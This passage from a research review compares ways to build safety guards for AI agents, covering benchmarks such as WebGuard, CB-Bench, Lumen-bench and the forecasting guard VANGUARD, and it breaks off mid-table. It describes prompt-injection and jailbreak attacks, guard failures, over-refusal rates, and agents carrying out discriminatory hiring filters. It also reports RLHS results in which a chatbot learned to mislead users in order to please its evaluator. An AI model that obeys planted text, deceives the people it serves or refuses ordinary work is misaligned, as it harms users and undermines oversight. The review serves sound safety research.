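A label alone gives a developer no way to make a guard stricter or more lenient. But before a language model outputs a label, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities can serve as a score. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, end the prompt just before the label and compare the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

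$$r = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}.$$

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.12 and "safe" 0.84, the score is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.84), or 0.125. By default, the guard flags any case that scores above 0.5. A developer who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe cases raises the threshold until no more than 1% of safe cases exceed it, then measures how many risky cases are still flagged.

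The model could instead write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but this works much worse at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues tested both methods without reasoning on QwQ-32B, a model from 2025. At a 1% false alarm rate, average recall was 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. Recall with stated confidence was zero on five of the nine test sets. Chegini and colleagues suggest that models use too few distinct numbers for a threshold to separate the most suspicious cases from the rest. SafePred's risk score is also a number written by the model, so it may have the same weakness.

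### Web actions before and after training

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,939 actions from 193 real websites, which human annotators sorted into three tiers. Safe actions, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it, have no lasting effect. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have serious or irreversible effects or may affect other people. When annotators could not tell what an action would do, they carried it out and could revise its label after seeing the result.

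The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of these actions. Its accuracy over the three tiers rose from below 40% to 80%, and its recall for high-risk actions from 20% to 76%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached 57.5% accuracy from screenshots and o3 about 60%. The next table gives recall for high-risk actions on each of the four test sets.

| Model, reading screenshots | Rarely visited sites | New subject areas | New sites in known areas | New actions on known sites |
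|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 39.0% | 47.5% | 42.0% |
| o3 | 31.2% | 38.7% | 50.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 14.0% | 22.3% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 86.0% | 66.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% |

The trained model did worst in subject areas its training data didn't cover, where it missed a third of the high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for a guard that has to stop payments and legal commitments, because one dangerous action in 20 would get through. The untrained models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

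This result counts against the expectation that reasoning about outcomes easily beats direct labelling, although the comparison was not a clean test of the two. The untrained models were prompted to consider unintended or irreversible effects and to reason step by step before giving the tier. The trained models output only the tier, because their training data contained no written reasoning. About two thousand labelled examples therefore helped a small model more than an instruction to think about effects helped much larger ones.

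High recall can also come from overcautious labelling. Using screenshots and without any training, GPT-4o-mini caught 78.2% of the high-risk actions on known sites, but it put only 6.5% of the low-risk actions in the correct tier.

Some of the errors seem to come from judging a button by its name. One model rated a click on "Checkout" as high-risk, although on that site the button only opened the next page of a booking. In a passport application, a model rated ticking a box to acknowledge the privacy terms as low-risk rather than safe, although only the final submission would have had legal effect. Zheng and colleagues conclude that better guards may need world models of websites. Both mistakes were false alarms, so in these cases prediction would have spared the user an interruption but would not have prevented harm.

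### Asking a model to spot risky instructions

In *SafeToolBench*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of prompting a model to notice risk before it uses any tools. Their test has 1,200 risky instructions for everyday apps, such as one to send a medical report to a group of colleagues. The simplest prompt tells the model to plan the tool calls but to refuse if it is sure the instruction is risky. A second version asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a third takes the majority verdict of three attempts.

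The researchers' own method, SafeInstructTool, replaces the single question with nine smaller ones. The model gives up to three points for each of nine features. Four concern the instruction, including how sensitive its data are. Three concern the tool, including whether its operation can be undone and how many people it affects. Two concern the combination, including whether the instruction misuses the tool. If $U$ is the total for the instruction, and $T_i$ and $C_i$ are the totals for tool $i$ and its combination with the instruction, the risk score is

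$$S = U + \max_i (T_i + C_i).$$

The maximum ensures that harmless calls cannot dilute the score of a dangerous one. The system flags any instruction that scores above 10.

| Share of risky instructions flagged | Llama 3.1 8B, one app | Llama 3.1 8B, several apps | GPT-4o, one app | GPT-4o, several apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction to refuse | 28.0% | 26.4% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11.4% | 23.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
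| Majority of three attempts | 29.2% | 28.3% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| SafeInstructTool | 44.0% | 45.5% | 80.7% | 83.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-4o and hurt Llama 3.1 8B, though it helped other models, in one case raising the share from 29.5% to 47.5%. Majority voting changed little, probably because the researchers kept randomness so low that the three attempts were nearly identical. SafeInstructTool did best with both models without ever predicting what a particular call will do. It accounts for effects through a fixed checklist, which includes questions about reversibility and scope. Without the three scores for the tool, GPT-4o's result on single-app instructions fell from 80.7% to 61.7%.

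The checklist still depends on the model's knowledge. One instruction told the agent to save a bill to an online drive and then delete a file named "Personal Privacy". GPT-4o gave the instruction 4 points, the tool 1 and the combination 2, for a total of 7. This fell below the threshold because the model had not treated deletion as irreversible. GPT-4o also missed the danger of setting an air conditioner to 0 degrees all night. A short prediction of what would happen to the sleeper might have revealed it.

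These scores measure only recall, since every instruction in the test is risky and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Xia and colleagues chose the threshold for their own method using safe instructions from another collection, but they did not measure how often the simpler prompts raise false alarms. Some of SafeInstructTool's advantage may therefore come from flagging instructions more readily.

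### Surface wording and effects

The main charge against direct labels is that they follow how a request sounds and not what it would lead to. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, make this charge precise by giving each request two binary values. Semantic risk $s$ is 1 if the wording sounds dangerous, and outcome risk $o$ is 1 if fulfilling the request would cause real harm. A model that attends only to wording gets a request right whenever $s = o$. It makes two kinds of error when they differ:

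- If $s = 0$ and $o = 1$, it answers a harmful request because the wording is innocent. The paper calls this a jailbreak.
- If $s = 1$ and $o = 0$, it refuses a harmless request because the wording is alarming. A question about how to "kill" a Python process is an example of this over-refusal.

Their benchmark, CB-Bench, contains 600 requests in 150 groups of four, with one request for each combination of the two values. Most of the 12 models they tested were much better at avoiding one error than the other. Gemma-3-12B answered 69% of the innocently worded harmful requests and refused 18% of the alarming harmless ones, while Llama-3-8B answered 18% and refused 65%. The model with the best combined score, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, still answered 20% and refused 38%. A version of that model trained to reason at length answered 18% and refused 57%.

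Telling a model to focus on consequences worked better than a general safety prompt against some attacks. When attackers reworded harmful requests persuasively, Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 73% of them with no special prompt, 35% with a general safety prompt and 27% with a prompt about consequences. When attackers added meaningless text to the requests, the consequence prompt did no better than the general one. These results fit the idea that thinking about consequences helps when the wording is misleading, while meaningless text disrupts the model in some other way.

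The models may already encode a request's outcome risk, even when they fail to use it. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations, using only requests whose wording and outcome matched. In the model's middle layers, this classifier identified the outcome risk of mismatched requests almost perfectly, although the model's answers often didn't reflect that risk. Writing out a prediction is one way to get a model to use this information in its verdict, but training a direct classifier on mismatched examples might do the same.

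The study tested whether chat models refuse requests, not whether guards block tool calls. A guard has more information because it receives the exact command and its arguments as well as the wording of the request. The "Checkout" error suggests that guards can still make the same mistake.

### Labels compared with what the calls do

Researchers can also run the labelled tool calls to see what they change. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests and 21 general-purpose tools, such as one that filters job candidates. The tools have neutral names, so a model cannot refuse only because a tool sounds harmful. A judge model, o4-mini, read each request, the reply and the tool calls, then gave a label and a short reason. The researchers later replayed the calls from 16,822 test sessions in a simulated company with 100 job candidates, 50 employees,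 and files and records.

| Judge's label | Sessions | Share in which the calls changed something |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with agreement or neutral text | 14,499 | 74.2% |
| Harmful, despite a refusal or objection in the text | 1,441 | 69.3% |
| Unclear, or with empty details | 197 | 44.7% |
| Defensive, such as a report to the compliance office | 685 | 97.7% |

About a quarter of the sessions that the judge labelled harmful changed nothing in the simulated company. In one session that did have an effect, a model filtered out single mothers, which removed eight of the 100 candidates in the replay. In another session, which the judge labelled unclear, a model tried to exclude applicants from public schools, but the call used field names that the simulated records did not contain, so nobody was removed. A different company's database might have had those fields. However carefully a guard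 reasoned about the call, it could not predict that this filter would fail without knowing which fields the database contained.

The defensive calls changed the company most often, because sending a report is itself a change. A guard that treated every predicted change as dangerous would block the responses that are most important to allow. The simulation was also simplified. For instance, it recorded the deletion of files that did not exist. Bonás and colleagues warn against treating its changes as a measure of harm.

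A human check suggests that the judge detected harmful intent fairly well. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. The judge flagged 38 of the 40 cases that the researcher considered harmful and wrongly flagged seven others. But it reviewed the calls after the models had made them, and every request in the main test was unethical, so these figures do not measure how often a guard would interrupt ordinary work.

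### Reasoning without a predicted outcome

A gain from consequence simulation might come from reasoning in general, because any text a model writes before the label gives it more computation. A model can reason about whether the user authorized an action, which rule applies or how to read a label's definition without predicting what will happen next. To attribute the gain to prediction, a study has to compare prediction with this other kind of reasoning.

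Reasoning in general has mixed effects on safety labels. Chegini and colleagues tested how well models detected harmful text with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually raised accuracy at the default threshold, but it lowered recall when few false alarms were allowed. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reasoning lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a 1% false alarm rate.

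This happens because reasoning makes a model more certain even when it is wrong. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Suppose a test has 1,000 safe texts, so that a 1% limit allows ten false alarms. If reasoning gives 100 of the safe texts the same near-certain scores as most of the risky ones, the threshold has to be set above at least 90 of those 100 to stay within the limit, and the guard then misses most of the risky texts too. A predicted disaster could push a guard's score to the extreme in the same way, although this study did not test predictions.

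Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered much of the loss on a different task, checking whether answers agreed with their source documents. On one set of questions about Covid, though, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at the strict threshold from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the two scores raised it further to 79.2%. A guard could combine a direct score with a simulation score in the same way, but it would have to run both methods.

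Work from 2026 also casts doubt on whether reasoning helps models label text. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When the model generated its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that its verdict was largely fixed before it wrote the reasoning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) likewise says that existing guards that reason do not consistently outperform those that don't.

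*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found a similar pattern when models themselves decide whether to refuse a request. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. None of the four models improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Written reasons can still be useful for training. The guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) is trained on written reasons but does not write any when it classifies a case. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes another guard that replaces written reasoning with internal representations. On two of three tests resembling its training data and four of six others, this second guard had a higher F1 than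 the reasoning model used to train it. Developers might keep some of the benefit of simulation, without generating a written prediction for every action, by training a direct classifier on predicted outcomes in the same way.

Reasoning may help more with judging agent actions than with labelling short texts, and Na acknowledges that current text benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit. The evidence from agents is also mixed. In WebGuard's new subject areas, extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 61.2% to 65.6% when the model was given the page as text, but lowered its recall for high-risk actions from 40.5% to 34.4%.

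Wu and colleagues propose a remedy for over-reliance on wording, and their experiment comes closer to separating the effect of prediction from that of other reasoning. They fine-tuned two chat models on three versions of a set of about 4,000 examples. One version contained only the final answers, another added general reasoning about safety, and the third, called CS-Chain-4k, contained reasoning about consequences. The table shows the results on the mismatched requests in CB-Bench. Lower is better in every column.

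| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

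All three versions made the models refuse far more harmless requests than before. Compared with training on answers alone, general safety reasoning reduced these refusals by 14 points for Qwen and 21 for Mistral, and reasoning about consequences reduced them by only about two more. With reasoning about consequences, the share of harmful requests that the models answered was also three to five points lower than with general reasoning, but the models trained on answers alone answered the fewest.

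Reasoning about consequences was therefore somewhat better than general safety reasoning on both kinds of error, but either kind of reasoning produced most of the drop in refusals. The small difference between them may have another cause, because, according to the paper, the consequence examples came from a larger model than the general ones did. A test of guards would need the same model to write both kinds of reasoning, at similar length, about the same proposed tool calls.

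## Tests that change only whether an outcome is predicted

The most direct way to measure the value of prediction is to take a guard that predicts outcomes, remove the predictions and change nothing else. Xiong and colleagues came close to doing this with JANUS, a training method they published in July 2026 and used to train a guard called VANGUARD. Forecasting and judging happen in separate calls, so they could drop the forecast and keep the judge.

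### How VANGUARD learns to forecast and judge

VANGUARD starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. To get enough examples of agent behavior leading toward harm, Xiong and colleagues simulated agent runs. Language models wrote a user's instruction, a set of tools and a rule for grading the run. Another model played the agent, and another generated the tools' responses, so no real tools ran. In some runs, the user wanted something harmful. In others, an email or file contained planted text meant to redirect the agent, or the agent made a mistake on its own, such as sending a message when the user had asked only for a draft. A reviewing model rejected runs that did not show the intended risk.

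The researchers then cut each run at its key decision points. The guard reads the part before a cut, called the *prefix*, and has to forecast the part after it, called the *continuation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summarized each continuation and labelled each prefix. This produced 75,180 training examples: 34,100 safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe. A prefix counts as unsafe if it contains enough evidence that the run will lead to harm, and as potentially unsafe if the risk is real but the harmful intent isn't explicit.

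One model learns both tasks by reinforcement learning. For each prefix it writes eight forecasts, and for each forecast it writes eight judgements. A judgement earns the reward

$$r^D = 0.9\,\ell + 0.1\,\phi,$$

where $\ell$ scores whether the label is correct and $\phi$ whether the output has the right format. A forecast earns

$$r^A = 0.5\,\mathrm{Sim}(S, s) + 0.5\,u,$$

where $S$ is the forecast and $s$ is GPT-5.5's summary of what happened next. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how far each of the two texts supports the other, and $u$ is the average reward of the eight judgements made with that forecast in view. The second formula links the two tasks, because a forecast earns more if it helps the judge reach the correct label.

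For example, suppose one forecast has a similarity of 0.8, and all eight of its judgements are in the right format but only two are correct. Its usefulness is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325, and its total reward is about 0.56. Another forecast has a similarity of 0.6, but six of its judgements are correct, so its usefulness is 0.775 and its total reward is about 0.69. Training compares each forecast with the average of its group, so in a group of only these two it would favour the second, even though it is the less accurate forecast.

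The method also compares judgements within a group of eight that share a forecast. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing, so the method uses a group whose rewards differ.

The model is prompted to forecast what the agent is "most likely to do next", so even a perfect forecaster would leave out unlikely disasters. The usefulness reward might encourage the model to mention a less likely harm, but the similarity reward discourages this because the harm is usually absent from the real continuation. The judge can choose "potentially unsafe" when doubt remains, but that label doesn't stop the agent.

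### Removing the forecast

On four benchmarks, VANGUARD's average attack success rate was 7.1%, compared with 23.0% for six other defences. Those defences differ from it in their models, prompts and training, so the gap is weak evidence of prediction's effect. Xiong and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time, which give better evidence of that effect.

These tests used three of the benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases with text planted to take over the agent. AgentLAB has 400 attacks that unfold over many turns. The third set is 570 cases from LPS-Bench, which tests long-range planning. The table gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed, then the attack success rate on each benchmark and the average over all three.

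| Version of the guard | Ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks | AgentLAB attacks | LPS-Bench | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 68.0% | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% | 43.2% |
| Full VANGUARD | 68.0% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| No forecast when judging | 55.7% | 7.8% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 12.3% |
| No forecasting in training either | 52.6% | 9.2% | 14.3% | 21.1% | 14.9% |
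| True future supplied | 68.0% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.2% |

Without the forecast, the guard let more attacks through and also stopped more ordinary work. The forecast therefore seems to have helped the judge tell dangerous runs from harmless ones, because a forecast that only made the guard stricter would have stopped more ordinary work along with more attacks.

Learning to forecast lowered average attack success from 14.9% to 12.3% even when the guard wrote no forecast. Writing the forecast as well lowered it to 7.2%, so learning alone accounts for about a third of the total improvement. Practice at predicting what agents do may teach a model which early signs matter, and a direct classifier could use that knowledge without writing a prediction.

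*SafeMCP* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on consequences. Its guard first learns how the environment responds to actions. Leaving out that stage made the guard less safe and less useful on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests that take several steps. But SafeMCP still reasons ahead when it runs, so this result does not show whether the benefit comes from learning to predict outcomes alone or also depends on writing out predictions.

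VANGUARD still had an average attack success rate of 5.2% when it was given the true future instead of its own forecasts. Better forecasts alone would therefore not have prevented these failures, which must come from the judge or from intervening too late. The model's own forecasts achieved about 70% of the improvement that the true future brought over judging with no forecast. That share is surprisingly high for an 8-billion-parameter model, although the no-forecast baseline is probably too pessimistic.

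### How well the comparison isolates prediction

VANGUARD's judge always had a forecast during training, so its result without one is a pessimistic baseline. Some of the rise from 7.2% to 12.3% when the researchers removed the forecast may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of useful information. If so, the comparison overstates the value of writing a forecast and understates the value of learning to make one.

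The version trained without forecasting does not have this handicap, but it did worse on AgentDojo and AgentLAB than an ordinary Qwen3-8B with no guard training. With the ordinary model, the attack success rate was 6.6% on AgentDojo and 12.3% on AgentLAB, both lower than with the trained version. The ordinary model also let the agent finish more ordinary tasks, 58.8% against 52.6%. The training clearly helped only on LPS-Bench, where it cut attack success from 32.3% to 21.1%.

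The trained version is therefore a weak example of direct classification, which gained far more from training in WebGuard. The gain may have been smaller here because training without forecasts gives the method fewer groups of judgements to choose from, so it may learn nothing from more of the examples. A better-trained direct classifier might have closed much of the gap.

Xiong and colleagues trained and evaluated each configuration only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. If the test cases are treated as independent, the difference on LPS-Bench between judging with and without a forecast is more than four standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of cases. On ordinary tasks, the difference is 66 against 54 completed out of 97, which is less than two standard errors. The difference between the two versions that wrote no forecast is smaller still on every measure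 except LPS-Bench. These calculations don't include variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning and can be measured only by repeating the training.

Another concern is that GPT-5.5 wrote both the labels and the summaries. If it misunderstood a run, both would probably contain the same mistake, and a model that learned to imitate the summaries would get better at reproducing the wrong labels. This weakness in the training data can't easily explain the results above, because the benchmarks have their own evaluators. The simulated agent may matter more. It was an "uncensored" model, altered to refuse less, while the agent in the tests was an ordinary Qwen3-32B. A forecaster trained on the uncensored model's behavior could expect Qwen3-32B to comply with harmful requests that it would refuse.

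Finally, writing a forecast gives the model up to 512 extra tokens of computation, and the study has no control in which the model reasons at equal length about something other than the future. The better results with the true future show that accurate content helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit of VANGUARD's own forecasts came from their content rather than from the extra computation.

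### Rewarding forecasts for accuracy or usefulness

Xiong and colleagues also varied the reward for forecasts. One variant rewarded only similarity to the real continuation, and another rewarded only usefulness to the judge. A third, "decoupled" variant trained forecasting and judging separately.

| Reward for forecasts | Ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks | AgentLAB attacks | LPS-Bench | Average attack success |
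|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and usefulness | 68.0% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Similarity only | 35.1% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Usefulness only | 39.2% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 17.2% | 12.9% |
| Decoupled | 63.9% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 48.4% | 25.4% |

Training forecasts only for accuracy gave about the same average attack success rate as training without forecasts (14.5% compared with 14.9%), but the agent trained with forecasts completed fewer ordinary tasks (34 of 97 compared with 51). This looks like objective mismatch, in which training for accuracy does not produce better decisions.

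Rewarding only usefulness has the opposite weakness, because the forecaster can earn a high reward by writing whatever leads the judge to the correct label, even if it is false. It might describe a refusal whenever it thinks a run is safe and a harmful tool call whenever it thinks a run is dangerous. The forecast would then be a direct classification written as a description of events, which the ban on evaluative words would not prevent. The similarity reward penalizes such invention, which may be why the two rewards worked better together.

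The decoupled variant's result is harder to explain. This variant still forecasts and judges, yet its attack success rate on LPS-Bench was 48.4%, more than twice that of the version with no forecasting. A judge that was not trained to work with a particular forecaster may give too much weight to its forecasts of harmless outcomes. If this result is reliable, adding a separately trained world model to an existing guard could make the guard worse.

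The researchers then varied the weight on usefulness between these extremes, with similarity taking up the rest. The results do not form a smooth curve:

| Weight on usefulness | Ordinary tasks completed | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 56.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.50 | 68.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 46.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 39.2% | 12.9% |

At a weight of 0.75, attack success was lower than with the true future supplied, but the agent completed less than half of its ordinary tasks. The guard had become stricter but did not necessarily predict outcomes better. When the weight rose to 1, attack success nearly quadrupled, even though the guard let the agent complete fewer tasks. With only one training run at each weight, some of these changes may be due to chance in training, as may some of the differences between the reward variants.

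### Judging from the start of a run

A forecast should be most useful early in a run, before the harm is visible. Xiong and colleagues tested this by letting each guard see only the first quarter, half or three quarters of a run. The table shows attack success averaged over the same three benchmarks. None of the three guards compared with VANGUARD writes a forecast. TS-Guard is the guard from *ToolSafe*.

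| Guard | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VANGUARD | 28.0% | 17.5% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.8% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 24.6% | 30.4% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| TS-Guard | 41.3% | 27.5% | 23.4% | 19.2% |

From the halfway point on, VANGUARD had the lowest average attack success. With only the first quarter of the steps, when foresight should have helped most, Qwen3Guard did better because of LPS-Bench, where its attack success was 33.2% and VANGUARD's was 49.8%. The planning mistakes in that test often depend on facts that come up later, which a forecast from the opening steps cannot include.

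Attack success against Qwen3Guard on LPS-Bench rose to 50.0% when the guard was given the whole run. Attack success against Llama Guard on AgentLAB rose from 20.3% to 31.3% and then fell to 14.0% as the guard was given more of the run. More evidence should not normally make a guard this much worse, so ten-point differences in this table may not mean much.

The test also compares VANGUARD with guards that differ from it in ways besides prediction. Testing the versions without forecasts on partial runs would show whether VANGUARD's advantage comes from prediction.

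### Two benchmarks for later risks

In work published in November 2026, Zhao and colleagues examined forecasts separately from any guard. They had models read recorded runs from two benchmarks, and compared estimates of a later action's risk made with and without writing out the steps in between. The forecasts didn't affect anything in this part of the paper. The paper also reports live tests of predictive guards and experiments with altered forecasts.

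The first test is HarnessAudit-Bench, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its 210 tasks cover eight areas of digital work, including finance, healthcare and software. Every request is harmless, but the agent may overstep its permissions while fulfilling it, for example by reading a file it has no right to open, even if it finishes the job correctly. The average task has 8.5 useful tools, 27.9 forbidden ones and 18.7 unnecessary ones, along with records that look relevant but are off limits.

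Hidden rules cover the use of tools, access to resources and the flow of information. After each run, an evaluator checks the logs against these rules. The *safety adherence* score starts at full marks for each of the three kinds of rule, subtracts penalties weighted by severity, and averages the results. Separate scores measure whether the agent chose valid actions and how much of the task it completed. An action can therefore be "risky" in this benchmark because it breaks a rule, even if nobody is harmed.

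The second benchmark, *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), puts an agent in simulated homes. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, and it checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right point in the task. If an agent puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, the run fails even though the final scene looks fine, because the plate should have been cleaned first. About a quarter of the risks need a precaution before a dangerous step, and the rest need one afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

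Lu and colleagues also compared a prompt that only reminded the agent to consider hazards with one that required it to name the possible risks before it planned. On average, naming risks improved safety by 9.3% but lowered task success by 9.4%.

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the share of required precautions that the agent took rose from 42.0% to 67.9%, while the share of tasks it finished fell from 66.5% to 49.1%. The share it finished safely rose from 27.3% to 29.8%. The agent was planning its own actions rather than judging someone else's, and a list of hazards is less specific than a predicted outcome. Still, the result shows that a large rise in caution can bring only a small rise in tasks finished safely.

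### Forecasting later risks at once or step by step

In the forecasting test by Zhao and colleagues, a model receives the history of a run, the next proposed action, some safety rules and a horizon $h$. It must say whether the action at that horizon will be risky, name the rules it will break and explain why. If the proposed action is number $t$ in the run, the correct label is

$$y_{t,h} = y_{t+h-1},$$

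the recorded label of the action $h - 1$ places later. The longest horizon is 6 on HarnessAudit-Bench and 3 on IS-Bench.

In the "Direct" mode, the model estimates the risk at the requested horizon without first writing out the intermediate steps. In the "Iterative" mode, it first predicts the continuation step by step. At $h = 1$, the Direct mode amounts to direct classification with an explanation. At longer horizons, it is also a forecast, because the model has to estimate whether an action that nobody has yet proposed will break a rule. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of writing the intermediate steps, which is close to the question about guards but not identical to it.

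The researchers tested seven models, five on each benchmark. The models received either the full rules for the task or rules extracted from other tasks. On IS-Bench, a third condition gave them only general advice about household safety. Besides accuracy, precision and recall, the researchers measured *risk consistency*, which is the share of cases marked risky by either the record or the forecast in which the forecast names at least one rule that the action broke, so a correct prediction of risk doesn't count if it names only the wrong rules.

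Which mode did better depended on the model, the measure and the horizon. Recall and risk consistency often dropped after the first horizon, even when accuracy stayed fairly steady. Some curves on IS-Bench recovered later. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to predict how environments respond to agents, had comparatively stable recall in the Direct mode.

For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit-Bench, which mode did better depended on the horizon and the measure. At the first horizon, the Direct mode with the full rules had the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the four conditions. At the sixth horizon with the full rules, the Iterative mode had higher accuracy than the Direct mode but lower recall and risk consistency. The Iterative mode must therefore have raised fewer false alarms, and choosing by accuracy alone would favor it even though it missed more of the risky cases.

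A likely explanation is that a step-by-step forecast commits the model to one continuation. If a run could plausibly continue in ten ways and three of them break a rule, the forecast will usually follow one of the other seven, and the model will then judge the run safe. A model that estimates the risk directly can take all ten into account. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the calculation for rare disasters, where a single predicted outcome tends to leave out the dangerous cases.

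The drop in recall at later horizons probably overstates the problem for a real guard. Suppose an agent publishes private data at horizon 3 and the model predicts this for horizon 4. The scoring counts a miss at horizon 3 and a false alarm at horizon 4, although a guard acting on the forecast would have stopped the leak. The recording also contains only one continuation, and the agent might have acted differently on another attempt, so even an ideal forecaster would make mistakes.

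The mix of cases also changes with the horizon. Runs that end before a given horizon are not scored at that horizon, so longer runs make up a larger share of the cases at later horizons, and Liu and colleagues found that violations accumulate in longer runs. For these reasons, comparing the two modes at the same horizon is more informative than looking at the decline from one horizon to the next.

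### Training on simulated consequences

The tests so far concern guards and forecasts, but predicted outcomes could also improve the scores that developers use to train a model. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is the closest test of this. It trains chatbots that give advice, using a score for the quality of the advice rather than the danger of an action.

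In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This feedback resembles direct classification. An evaluator who has just read shopping advice must guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating, and training then rewards the exaggeration. RLHS is more like consequence simulation, because a world model first simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback.

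Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop in which a user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the user can't and has to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the user, the evaluator and the world model, and the chatbots were the smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The user's *true utility* is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

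With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B learned to please the evaluator and mislead the user. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model, so the world model didn't have to be larger than the model in training to remove most of the incentive to mislead.

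Their theorem describes how the benefit depends on how far ahead the evaluator can see. It assumes an evaluator who tends to prefer the better outcome, with some random error. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the probability of preferring one outcome to another lies within

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right).$$

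Here $\Delta R$ is the true difference in long-run value, $\beta$ is how reliably the evaluator picks the better outcome, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less each later step counts, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible at one step. The term after the ± is the most that the unseen future could change the comparison. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this term is 9 when the evaluator sees no later steps, 3.1 when it sees ten and 0.05 when it sees fifty. The largest possible $\Delta R$ in this example is 10, so without hindsight the feedback may carry almost no information about long-run value.

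The theorem covers only consequences that come too late for the evaluator to see, and it does not limit the error from a world model that simulates the wrong consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm if the chatbot cannot influence them. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's input, so that a persuasive chatbot has nothing to gain from misleading it. A developer who penalizes an agent for dangerous actions can follow this advice only in part, because the world model has to read the proposed action, which the agent chooses. The developer can leave out the agent's own explanations, as Anthropic does for its classifier, but the agent could still learn which commands lead to harmless-looking predictions.

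The human study tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half of the participants used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the study counted returns as regret.

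| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
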